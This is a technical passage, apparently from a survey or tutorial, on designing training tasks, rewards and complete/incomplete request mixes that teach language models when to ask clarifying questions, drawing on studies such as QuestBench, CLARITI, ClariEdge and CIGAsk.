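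The method has a language model propose five possible intents and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each intent, it then simulates the user's reply to a question and estimates how good the final answer would be.

The researchers compared this with a version that values any reduction in uncertainty about the intent. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another uncertainty-based version gave answers of similar quality when the conversation ended with the model's answer, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of the uncertainty they removed evidently made little difference to the answer.

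A longer list of readings doesn't always make better training data. If the men's and women's teams had won the same number of championships, for example, the two readings of the Louisville question would have the same answer. The builder should merge such readings or drop the question. Otherwise, the model practices asking about a difference that doesn't affect the user.

Answers in this study can also earn partial credit. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 1, so an answer that partly serves several intents can score higher than one that serves a single intent perfectly and fails for the rest.

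### Answering every reading at once

A model can also answer every reading instead of asking which one the user meant. For the Louisville question, it could give one number for the men's team and another for the women's, and the user would get what they needed without sending a second message.

Berant and colleagues let the model guess, list several answers or ask a question. The model earns up to 100 points for accuracy, and loses *α* points for each question and *β* points for each word of its final answer. A question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than *α* points, and another answer is worth adding if it does so by more than *β* times its number of words.

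The table applies this rule to readings with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, with a 20-point penalty for asking a question. It leaves out the penalty for the first answer, which is the same in every row.

| What the model does | Ten-word answers, *β* = 0.7 | 300-word drafts, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 60 | 60 |
| Covers the two most common readings | 83 | 60 |
| Covers all three | 86 | 40 |
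| Asks | 80 | 80 |

Listing the possible answers works better than asking when the answers are short. For the drafts, asking is better even though each word carries a smaller penalty, because users don't want to read three announcements to find the right one. Listing is also unsuitable for actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing the announcement to staff, because the agent can't send every version.

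In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to list up to five readings of a request, each with its answer. For ambiguous questions, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model includes. For clear questions, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so adding two wrong answers to a right one cuts the reward to a third.

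On a set of questions about short passages, the new model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the reference answers, compared with 75.1 for an earlier model that learned to ask clarifying questions. This doesn't show which strategy is better, because the two systems use different underlying models and the one that asks is older. The new model also listed too many answers. When the question was clear, only 40.7% of its answers matched the reference. It was more precise at writing database queries, where a program could check the results during training.

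Long lists of readings soon become impractical. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may work better when there are more than about five readings. The ASQA team, who wanted one paragraph to cover every reading, dropped questions with more than six.

If length isn't penalized, a model may learn to list readings instead of asking, as with search facets, because covering all three readings earns 1 and asking earns 0.8. A length penalty corrects this while still allowing short lists. Berant and colleagues stated the penalties in their model's instructions and varied them during training. On AmbigQA, the model asked in 55% of conversations when questions carried no penalty and in 18% when each carried a 20-point penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same kind of instructions without the training, asked more often as the penalty for questions increased.

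## Checking that the missing details matter and can be recovered

A hidden detail isn't always worth asking about. If the builder hides who will read the office-move announcement, almost any model will still write it for staff. The detail is guessable, so asking about it wastes the user's time.

Removing a detail can also leave a request that is different but complete. Suppose the manager wanted to address only the sales team, and the builder removes that detail. A model can then write a good announcement for everyone, and nothing in the request suggests that it should ask about the audience.

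Other details can't be obtained by asking. For example, the reward might require the same opening line as last year's announcement when the manager doesn't remember it.

A good training task hides details that are both necessary and recoverable. A detail is necessary if the model can't succeed without it except by luck, and recoverable if the user can supply it when the model asks a reasonable question.

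### A test in four runs

A builder can check most of this by running the same model on four versions of a task, several times each. Suppose the average scores for the office move are:

| Run | What the model gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The complete task | 1.0 |
| No questions | Only the visible request | 0.4 |
| Details supplied | The visible request and a list of the hidden details | 0.9 |
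| Simulated user | The visible request and a user who answers questions | 0.8 |

The gaps between these scores point to different problems:

| Gap | Size | What a large gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete − no questions | 0.6 | The hidden details matter |
| Complete − details supplied | 0.1 | The rewriting damaged the request, or the model uses details badly when they arrive separately |
| Details supplied − simulated user | 0.1 | The model didn't ask for some details, or the user didn't provide them |
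| Simulated user − no questions | 0.4 | Asking helped |

The complete run comes first, because if the model fails even with every detail, the other scores are hard to interpret. The no-question baseline doesn't have to be zero (it was 14.8% in Pranav M R and colleagues' image study), but it must be low enough that questions can raise the score. Comparing the runs detail by detail also helps, because an average of 0.4 could mean that the model always guesses the same two details out of five. If so, the builder can stop hiding those two.

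Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, combine three of the scores into one measure, called recovery:

$$\rho = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{user}} - R_{\text{no questions}}}{R_{\text{complete}} - R_{\text{no questions}}}$$

For the office move, this is 100 × (0.8 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.4), or about 67%, so asking questions recovered about two-thirds of the performance lost when the details were hidden.

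Their results also show why a builder should test the simulated user with a useless question. In their test, the simulated user was a program that answered each question by picking one fact from a list. Recovery was 26.9% with Llama 3 8B's questions and 22.5% with a dummy that just repeated the original task. The researchers suspect that the program favoured facts that shared words with the question. If a dummy question does nearly as well as a real one, the simulated user is revealing details that the question didn't ask for.

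For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had annotators put three to five gaps in each of a set of software and database tasks by removing information, making it vague or adding a contradiction. The team kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and if at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given the information needed to resolve every gap. The annotators also had to choose gaps whose answers an agent couldn't find by searching or guessing, and make sure that one answer didn't reveal another.

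Four models, given three attempts at each of the 150 database tasks, solved between 86% and 91% of them when the missing details were supplied, and between 5% and 39% when they had to ask. An agent needs every missing detail to pass, so it can ask well about most of them and still fail. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the details. If the details were independent, an agent with that success rate would obtain all four in a task 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's score of 39%.

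Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B on 120 of the tasks. After training, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. They didn't train a second model on unfiltered tasks, so it's unclear how much the filtering helped.

### Details that turn out not to matter

Toles and colleagues found that removing apparently essential information often makes no difference. They used HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia. Annotators had marked the facts each question depends on, and the team deleted one at random. Only 27.6% of 7,404 examples improved with any of the facts the answering program could supply.

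A model may still answer correctly without the missing fact because another fact contains the same information, the model has memorized the missing one, or the annotators marked a fact that wasn't needed. The model may also reach the right answer through a superficial clue. For example, a question might give Napoleon's height and ask whether he or Shaquille O'Neal was taller. A model that knows O'Neal was a very tall basketball player can answer without being given his height.

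Some of the other examples may have been too hard for the model answering the trivia questions, the small Flan-T5-Base, which sometimes failed even when given the deleted fact. The complete run would separate these examples from the guessable ones.

An agent may also find the missing detail in its surroundings. The instructions Huang and colleagues used to create AM-Bench's incomplete tasks require checking everything the agent can see, including its tools' names, descriptions, outputs and error messages. If the request no longer specifies the report's required format but a tool returns it, the agent has no reason to ask. The instructions also require the record of changes to be kept outside the agent's workspace.

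The agent can notice some gaps only after it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it successfully asked about fell from 61% to 11%. All four runs should therefore use the same tools and files as the training episodes.

### Sorting tasks by repeated attempts

LHAW's score for each segment, criticality × (1 − guessability), only predicts whether a detail matters, so Pu and colleagues tested the predictions by having Gemini 3 Flash attempt each incomplete request three times. They recorded whether each attempt succeeded and its end state, meaning which of the task's checkpoints it passed. The table shows how they sorted 233 requests made from 13 workplace tasks.

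| Label | Result of the three attempts | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All failed | 146 |
| Divergent | At least one succeeded, but the end states differed | 54 |
| Benign | All succeeded | 15 |
| New task | All failed with the same end state, and a judge decided that the agent had done what the request said | 18 |

Benign requests are missing only details that the agent can guess. Divergent requests, where the agent succeeds in some attempts and fails in others, can still be useful for training, because an agent that succeeds once in three attempts may have been lucky.

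Three attempts are too few to sort individual requests reliably. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1 - p)^n$$

An agent that succeeds on a request 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row. About a third of such requests would therefore be labeled "outcome-critical", although the agent can sometimes do them without asking. Bringing that share below 5% would take nine attempts per request. The benign label is also uncertain, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row. When Gemini 3 Flash attempted 40 of the outcome-critical requests again in the main evaluation, it solved 7% of them.

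For training, the gap between the success rates with and without asking matters more than the label. If a model succeeds 30% of the time by guessing and 90% after asking, the task still rewards asking.

The workplace labels have another weakness. Few agents could finish these tasks, so the team selected ones on which agents passed at least half the checkpoints on average. For four of the 13, no reference model succeeded even with the complete request, so any request made from them would fail every time, whatever the builder removed. Pu and colleagues avoided this problem in the other two sources by keeping only tasks that every reference model could solve when complete.

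Whether a detail is necessary also depends on the agent. The table shows how many of the 31 outcome-critical requests from SWE-Bench Pro, the set of software repairs, each of four agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Complete | No questions | Can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% |

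GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical requests without the missing details, but Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly half. Part of this difference probably comes from how the team assigned the labels. GPT-5.2 also solved all of the divergent and benign requests, and scores of exactly 0% and 100% are what would happen if the labels came from its own attempts.

Builders should therefore measure the no-question baseline with the model they plan to train, and again as that model improves. Testing several models, as Trinh and colleagues did, is safer for a task set that other people will use.

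### Requests that are complete but different

The four scores can't show whether removing a detail has created a new task. One LHAW request is for all users aged 18 to 34. The model scores well on the full request, badly when it is shortened to "all users", and well again when the age range is supplied, which is the same pattern a useful training task would produce. But no sensible person would ask whether "all users" has an age limit, and a model that learns to ask will pester users whose requests are complete.

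Pu and colleagues' judge reads only the incomplete request and the agent's final responses. It checks whether all the attempts reached the same answer and whether that answer fulfills the request as written, without assuming any missing details.

This check could also discard hidden prohibitions. If the manager's request leaves out only the rule against naming the landlord, it is complete as written. An agent that names the landlord every time would always fail in the same way, and the judge would probably call the request a new task. But builders need such examples because agents rarely ask about restrictions. It seems reasonable to keep one if the agent can see a reason to ask, such as a lease marked confidential. Without such a clue, the model would have to ask about secrecy in every request.

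### When the answer doesn't help

A model can ask the right question, get the missing detail from the user and still produce the wrong result. *Clarification Is Not Enough* describes this as the main remaining problem in a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. In one of them, the user asks for "the percentage change in net sales in that period", the assistant asks which product, and the user says "Frozen Kefir". The assistant still has to find the 2018 and 2019 sales figures in the table and calculate that sales rose by 12.76%.

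Before training, Llama 3 8B asked a question on 0.3% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen2.5 7B on 5%. After supervised fine-tuning, they asked on 68% and 71%. But when they asked, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time.

These figures don't show how well the models used the answers, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" to any question that differed in meaning from the reference question. A model that asked about the year instead of the product never learned which product the user meant. The models also struggled with clear questions, answering only 38% and 36% correctly after training. The run with details supplied would separate these two causes of failure. If the models still fail when they know the product, they need practice with the calculation; otherwise, they need to ask better questions.

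Details can also get lost between the answer and the result. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions about each of 189 programming tasks. Claude then wrote a clearer description of the task, and a model used this to write a formal specification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical statements. The simulated developer could see the reference specification, so the missing information was available.

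When Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the specifications, slightly fewer were correct after it asked questions than when it worked from the original description. The best result came from passing the description to GPT-5.6, which raised the share of correct specifications from 59.3% to 65.6%, a gain of 12 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score without questions, but did worse when Sonnet 4.6 could ask up to ten. The largest losses were in the part of the specification that covers what must be true of the program's output. Sonnet 4.6 held a new conversation for each of the other models, so some of the differences between them may come from the questions it asked.

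In other tests, models fail before they get an answer. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) uses research ideas that omit a decision needed to carry them out. GPT-5.6 Sol could ask for the missing information effectively when told where the gap was, but was much less reliable at finding the gap on its own. A builder can add a fifth run with the same hint, telling the model what kind of detail is missing but not its value.

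*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) isolates the decision to ask in a similar way. If an agent asks about the missing part of its goal, it receives the entire original task, so an incomplete answer can't be the reason it fails. In some failures, the agent put an object in the wrong box without ever asking for the missing sorting rule.

### An exact test for problems with one missing value

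For some problems, a program can prove that a detail is necessary. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) treats each problem as a set of variables, the rules that connect them, the values already known and a target to find. The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values don't determine the target. It is "1-sufficient" if learning the value of one more variable would determine the target.

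In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user asks how many she has now. With *x*₀ for the eggs she had, *x*₁ for those she ate and *y* for those left, the problem is:

$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1$$

The model can't find *y* without *x*₀, so it should ask how many eggs Janet had. Asking how many she ate would be useless, because the problem already gives that number.

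A task can have more than one right question. Suppose the office manager wants to know how many crates to order, at two crates per desk. The company needs a desk for every employee except the eight who work from home. The model could ask for the number of employees, subtract eight and double the result, or ask for the number of desks and double that. A fair reward has to give credit for either question.

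Li and colleagues built such problems from school maths, logic puzzles and a planning task with stacked blocks. For the maths problems, people solved the complete version and translated it into equations. The researchers dropped any version whose answer didn't match the original, then removed one value needed for the solution from each of the rest. The planning task also includes problems where a block's position is unknown but the shortest plan is the same wherever it is. The right response to these is that no question is needed, because a missing fact matters only if it could change the result.

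They also restored the missing values to check whether models failed because they couldn't solve the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least one completed version of 1,120 of the 1,150 logic puzzles. For those 1,120, it picked the right question from a list only 31% of the time. Newer models may do better than this 2024 one, but the comparison shows that a model that can solve a complete problem may still fail to identify the right question when details are missing.

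This method suits calculations, database queries and tool calls with fixed parameters. It doesn't suit tasks like writing an announcement for an office manager, because nobody can write equations that determine whether the manager will like it. QuestBench also assumes that the user knows the missing value, so it tests whether a detail is necessary but not whether the model can recover it by asking.

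### Which questions users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, by rewarding it for asking about the most useful categories of missing information. It asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. To design the rewards, they measured which information mattered in reports of software problems and which questions users could answer.

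The researchers began with 500 complete reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. GPT-5 labelled which of six categories of information each report contained, then wrote three versions of the report, each leaving out a random selection of those categories. People checked 50 of the rewritten reports. The coding agent attempted 700 of the rewritten reports without asking any questions, and the researchers trained statistical models to predict its success from the categories present.

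They used Shapley values to estimate how much each category contributed to a prediction. The Shapley value of a piece of information is the average change from adding it, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the software version, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the version and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points if it is added first and 25 if it is added after the version, so its value is 22.5. The version adds 5 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to 30 points, the full increase from adding both.

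The researchers scaled the results into weights for the reward. The table compares these with the share of questions that GPT-5 and CLARITI later asked about each category. (CLARITI's shares add up to only 96.6%.)

| Category | Weight | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version or environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
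| Steps to reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The weights are rough. Their confidence intervals overlap. The team also averaged the sizes of the Shapley values without their signs, so a category that lowered success would score as highly as one that raised it. The paper reports that the statistical models were over 80% accurate, against 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76% of these reports, so always predicting failure should be about 76% accurate. The weights also apply to whole categories, so a high weight for error messages doesn't prove that the error message matters in a particular report.

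To measure which questions users can answer, GPT-5 compared each question with the incomplete and complete reports. A question is answerable if the requested information appears only in the complete report, redundant if the incomplete report already contains it, and unanswerable if neither report contains it. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as the full error output. Unanswerable questions were often about the software's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run.

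The complete report is an imperfect substitute for a user's knowledge. For example, GPT-5 nano asked whether unwanted spaces in a PDF also appeared with other programming languages and in web pages. The judge called this unanswerable because the report didn't include the answer, but a real user could probably have checked in a few minutes. Real users may also have forgotten things they once wrote down.

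CLARITI started as Qwen3 8B. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples from a different set of software projects, then used GRPO on another 1,000 with this reward:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The first three terms are the share of questions that aren't redundant, the share that aren't repetitive or generic, and the share that are answerable. The last is the average weight of the categories the questions ask about. The program calculates the terms in this order, and if a set of questions falls below the threshold for one term, it earns nothing for the later terms. For example, if more than half the questions in a set are redundant, the set gets no credit for answerability. Otherwise, the model could earn that credit by asking for facts the user had already given.

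The table shows the results on 250 incomplete reports.

| Questions from | Issues resolved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI with the full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 |
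| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI resolved three more issues than GPT-5, effectively a tie, and asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe CLARITI's score as 88% of what the agent achieved with complete reports, but the agent reached 54% of that level without any questions. By Toles and colleagues' measure, CLARITI recovered 75% of the performance lost to missing information, and GPT-5 recovered 69%.

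The remaining gap of 4.8 points could come from poor questions or from poor use of the answers. The study has no run that adds all the missing details to the incomplete report, so it can't separate the two causes. Poor questions are part of the problem, because only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, almost the same share as GPT-5's. CLARITI asked fewer questions than GPT-5 mainly because it asked about more useful things. It could also ask nothing, as it did for one report where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable.

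Removing the answerability reward cut the success rate by 12.4 points, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its instructions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as often, at 33.9%, and the agent resolved 29.6% of issues with them. Other differences between the trained models may therefore explain as much of the drop as answerability does.

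## Mixing complete and incomplete requests

If every training request hides something, asking is always the right first move, and the model can learn to ask regardless of what the request says. Suppose a model scores 0.4 by answering the short office-move request at once and 0.8 by asking first. If the other tasks have similar gaps, training pushes the model towards asking every time. An office manager who types out all five details would still get a question about the length.

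Models that haven't been trained to ask questions seldom ask unnecessary ones. Su and Cardie found that most models, when given relevant passages, almost never asked for clarification of unambiguous questions. Training only on incomplete requests may correct a model's failure to ask necessary questions but teach it to ask unnecessary ones.

In reinforcement learning, complete requests teach the model not to ask unnecessary questions only if the reward includes a penalty for asking. Suppose the manager has already said that she wants French and the model asks about the language anyway. She repeats herself, and the model writes the same announcement it would have written without asking. The attempts with and without the question both earn 1.0, so GRPO discourages neither. If each question subtracts 0.2, the attempt that asked scores 0.8 and training discourages it. Supervised fine-tuning needs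 no penalty, because the example reply to a complete request is the finished announcement.

### Matched pairs

The complete requests shouldn't come from a different source than the incomplete ones. If they are more formal or cover other subjects, the model can learn to answer formal messages and question casual ones. A matched pair prevents this by using the same task twice, once with its details and once without:

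| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| "Write a 300-word announcement in French, for staff, of the office move on 12 May, without naming the new landlord" | Write it |
| "Write an announcement about the office move" | Ask |

The complete and incomplete versions of a request have the same subject and call for the same kind of work, so the model being trained can't use these to tell whether to ask a question. It also can't use tone if the same language model has rewritten both versions.

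Length is harder to balance between complete and incomplete versions of a request, because removing details makes the request shorter. After training on thousands of such pairs, a model could do well by asking a question whenever a request has fewer than ten words. Pairs that differ by a single detail help, since leaving out "on 12 May" removes only three words. The builder can also add short requests that are complete, such as a request to translate a single sentence.

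The strictest kind of pair keeps the wording of the request identical and changes only the accompanying context. For example, "Write an announcement about the office move" is complete if the manager has attached a memo with all the details, and incomplete without it. The model then has to check the context to tell the two apart.

Conversations naturally contain such cases. Berant and colleagues give an example from PACIFIC, a dataset of conversations about companies' financial reports. A user asks for the net carrying amount of long-term debt, and the table shows two years, so the assistant asks which one. The user says 2019, gets the figure and then asks, "How about 2018?" That question leaves out most of the request, but the earlier turns supply the rest.

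### Complete requests that look incomplete

He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, tested how much such requests matter. Their dataset, ClariEdge, has 3,892 examples of three kinds:

| Kind | Examples | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 1,071 | How "the fast food chain" grew in the US, when the documents describe several chains |
| Clear | 2,000 | What the capital of France is |
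| Clear but looks ambiguous | 821 | When "this division" offers its services, after naming the division |

The third kind came mainly from questions that a language model wrote to be ambiguous. Human reviewers then picked out the ones that the earlier conversation made clear. A builder can reuse failed attempts at writing incomplete requests in the same way. LHAW's "benign" requests, which an agent completed every time without the missing detail, would be good candidates.

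The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice, once on the whole training set and once without the clear questions that look ambiguous. The table shows how often each version correctly decided whether to ask.

| Test questions | Whole training set | Without the look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 84.6% | 97.1% |
| Clear | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Clear but looks ambiguous | 87.3% | 35.4% |

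When trained without the look-alikes, the model asked needless questions about nearly two-thirds of them, although most of its training examples were still clear questions. Easy complete requests evidently don't teach a model to check whether the context already contains the answer. Removing the look-alikes also raised the ambiguous share of the training set from 28% to 35%, which may explain a little of the change. But the model did almost as well as before on ordinary clear questions, so the kind of complete request probably mattered more than how many there were.

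Large models can make the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol, given written rules for when to ask, asked a question in response to 52% of the look-alikes and 28% of the ordinary clear questions. But some of the look-alikes are debatable. Two of the researchers labelled 80 test questions and disagreed on four, all among the 20 look-alikes.

### VagueBench's complete queries

VagueBench's test set consists of 250 complete queries, each matched with an intent-vague and a fully-vague version. The table shows how five versions of Qwen3.5-27B handled the complete queries. Coverage, scored from 0 to 1, measures how well the final answer matches the goals and details in the query.

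| Version | Ask rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.58 |
| Instruction that encourages questions | 42.8% | 0.59 |
| Extra computation to estimate uncertainty | 56.4% | 0.48 |
| Trained by imitation | 6.4% | 0.71 |
| Trained with the GRPO variant | 5.2% | 0.74 |

The two trained models differ in ask rate by only three queries out of 250.

Zhang and colleagues trained on material built from another 4,680 complete queries, but they don't say whether the model ever saw a complete query as an opening request. Their method maps the questions that could follow a request until nothing important is missing. A complete query is missing nothing at the start, so it would produce no questions to compare.

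They attribute the low ask rate on complete queries to the comparison within each group. When every available question would reveal little, they argue, the comparison discourages asking. Their training objective doesn't support this:

$$J = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{e \in G} \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{A}_e}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(y_e \mid p)$$

Here *G* is a group of candidate questions, *Â* is how far a question's reward lies above or below the group's average, *β* controls how much that difference affects the question's weight, and *π* is the probability that the model asks question *y* after conversation *p*. The group contains only questions, so the formula never compares asking with answering. The exponential is always positive, so even a below-average question gets a positive weight. With *β* = 1, a question one standard deviation below average gets a weight of 0.37. If all the questions are equally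 useless, each gets a weight of 1, and training still makes the model more likely to ask one of them.

The model trained by imitation had no group comparison and still asked questions in response to only 6.4% of complete queries, which is further evidence against the explanation. A more likely cause is that the training conversations end with an answer once the user has supplied the missing information, so the model learns when to stop asking. The untrained model's strong tendency to answer would also help keep the rate low.

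The models may also have learned to recognize the rewritten wording of the vague versions. The intent-vague versions are nearly as long as the originals, so length can't explain much of the result for them.

### A bonus for asking at the right time

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, from September 2026, introduces CIGAsk, a version of GRPO that rewards the model directly for deciding correctly whether to ask. This requires a label on each training question that says whether it is ambiguous. The researchers trained separate models on three datasets with very different mixes:

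| Dataset | Contents | Training questions | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | Conversations about financial tables and text | 15,087 | 16% |
| Abg-CoQA | Conversations about a passage, in which it may be unclear what a word refers to | 7,269 | 22% |
| AmbigNQ | General factual questions, many with several readings | 19,244 | 79% |

The model earns reward for an accurate final answer and for questions whose answers make the correct result more probable. On top of this, it gets a bonus or penalty of size *ρ*, which the researchers set to 0.3:

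| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +*ρ* | −*ρ* |
| Clear question | −*ρ* | 0 |

The bonus implies a threshold for asking. Suppose the model thinks a question is ambiguous with probability *p*. Considering only the bonus, asking is better when:

$$p\rho - (1-p)\rho > -p\rho \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If staying silent on a clear question also earned +*ρ*, the right-hand side would be (1 − 2*p*)*ρ* and the threshold would rise to one half. Giving no bonus for silence therefore makes the model more likely to ask. Because *ρ* cancels out, its value affects only the weight of the bonus relative to the other rewards.

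In practice, the threshold could be higher or lower. The bonus for informative questions lowers it, but CIGAsk also divides each attempt's lead by the spread of scores in its group, which raises the threshold again. With the bonus alone, the gap between asking and not asking is 2*ρ* for an ambiguous question and *ρ* for a clear one, and dividing by the spread would make these gaps equal and return the threshold to one half. Differences in answer quality also add to the spread, so the division only partly cancels the bonus's effect on the threshold.

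The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Version | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, always answers at once | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Untrained, always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Untrained, chooses for itself | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
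| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for informative questions | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |

Without the bonus, the model asked about few of the ambiguous questions. Including plenty of clear questions in the mix therefore limits needless clarifying questions, but the model also needs a strong enough incentive to ask about the ambiguous ones. These figures come from single training runs, and the model had instructions to ask when a question was ambiguous, which most real conversations wouldn't include.

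The same mix and bonus can produce a rate well below 26.0%. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same recipe, asked about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. The rate also depends on the test. The Qwen model asked about only 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions that it hadn't trained on.

### How many of the questions were needed

An ask rate of 26% on clear questions sounds modest beside 87.3% on ambiguous ones. But PACIFIC has about five clear questions for every ambiguous one, so most of the model's questions are needless. If *s* is the share of requests that are ambiguous, *a* the ask rate on those and *b* the ask rate on clear ones, the share of questioned requests that were ambiguous is:

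$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 requests. The last column uses the rates of the Gemma version.

| Ambiguous requests | Needed questions | Needless questions | Share needed | Share needed, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 247 | 15% | 58% |
| 16% | 140 | 218 | 39% | 83% |
| 50% | 437 | 130 | 77% | 96% |

In PACIFIC, where 16% of requests are ambiguous, only 39% of the requests that the Qwen model questioned were ambiguous. On a balanced test set, that figure would be 77%. A builder should therefore report how often the model questions incomplete requests and how often it questions complete ones, then use both rates to calculate this figure for the share of incomplete requests that users are likely to send. If that share is low, reducing needless questions matters most. The Gemma version misses slightly more ambiguous requests than the Qwen one, but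 most users would probably find it less annoying.

### Choosing the mix

The share of incomplete requests in training also affects what the model does when it is unsure. Suppose a certain kind of request is *L* times as common among ambiguous requests as among clear ones. With CIGAsk's bonus alone, and leaving out the division by the spread, asking pays when:

$$L > \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

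If 16% of the training requests are ambiguous, the model learns to ask only when *L* is above 2.6. If 50% are ambiguous, it learns to ask whenever *L* is above 0.5, which includes requests that are somewhat more typical of clear requests than of ambiguous ones. If that second model then met users whose requests were ambiguous only 16% of the time, it would ask when the chance of ambiguity was above 9%, instead of 33%.

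The simplest solution is to train on roughly the mix of complete and incomplete requests expected in use. But if incomplete requests are rare, the model gets little practice at choosing good questions. A builder can instead train on equal numbers of each and increase the penalty for needless questions. If 16% of requests in use are incomplete, the builder would multiply the penalty for asking about a complete request by 84/16, or 5.25.

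This adjustment has little effect in versions of GRPO that divide by the spread of rewards, because the division largely cancels the increase in the penalty. The builder can leave out the division, or keep the penalty unchanged and add more complete requests. None of this matters when the model can tell with certainty whether a request is complete, and the look-alikes in ClariEdge help it do so for more requests.

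### Stating the cost of a question

Berant and colleagues kept the ratio of ambiguous to clear training questions fixed, at two to one for AmbigQA and one to one for PACIFIC, and varied the penalty for asking a clarifying question. The stated penalty was 0, 2 or 20 points out of 100, so one model could learn several thresholds for asking. The model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

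Their tests of an untrained Gemma 2 9B show how the cost and the mix interact. The researchers made it either answer every PACIFIC question at once or ask one question first:

| | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Asks first | 62.7 | 68.9 |

Asking before answering raised accuracy by about 10.4 points on ambiguous questions and lowered it by 2.7 points on clear ones. By these figures, if asking carries no penalty, always asking beats never asking when more than about 20% of the questions are ambiguous. With a 2-point penalty for asking, the threshold rises to about 36%. With a 20-point penalty, never asking is better for any mix of questions, because the penalty exceeds the gain in accuracy.

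On the balanced test set, always asking would therefore be the better of the two habits if the penalty for asking were below about 3.9 points, but at PACIFIC's natural share of 16%, it would be worse even if users didn't mind the questions.

After training, the model asked a clarifying question for 42.9% of ambiguous PACIFIC questions and 20.6% of clear ones, averaged over the penalties. Some of the questions about clear requests were reasonable because a third of the episodes had no penalty for asking. The sequence of actions that turned out best in hindsight also included a question for 15.6% of the clear requests. If a model should not ask about complete requests, the stated penalty must never be zero.

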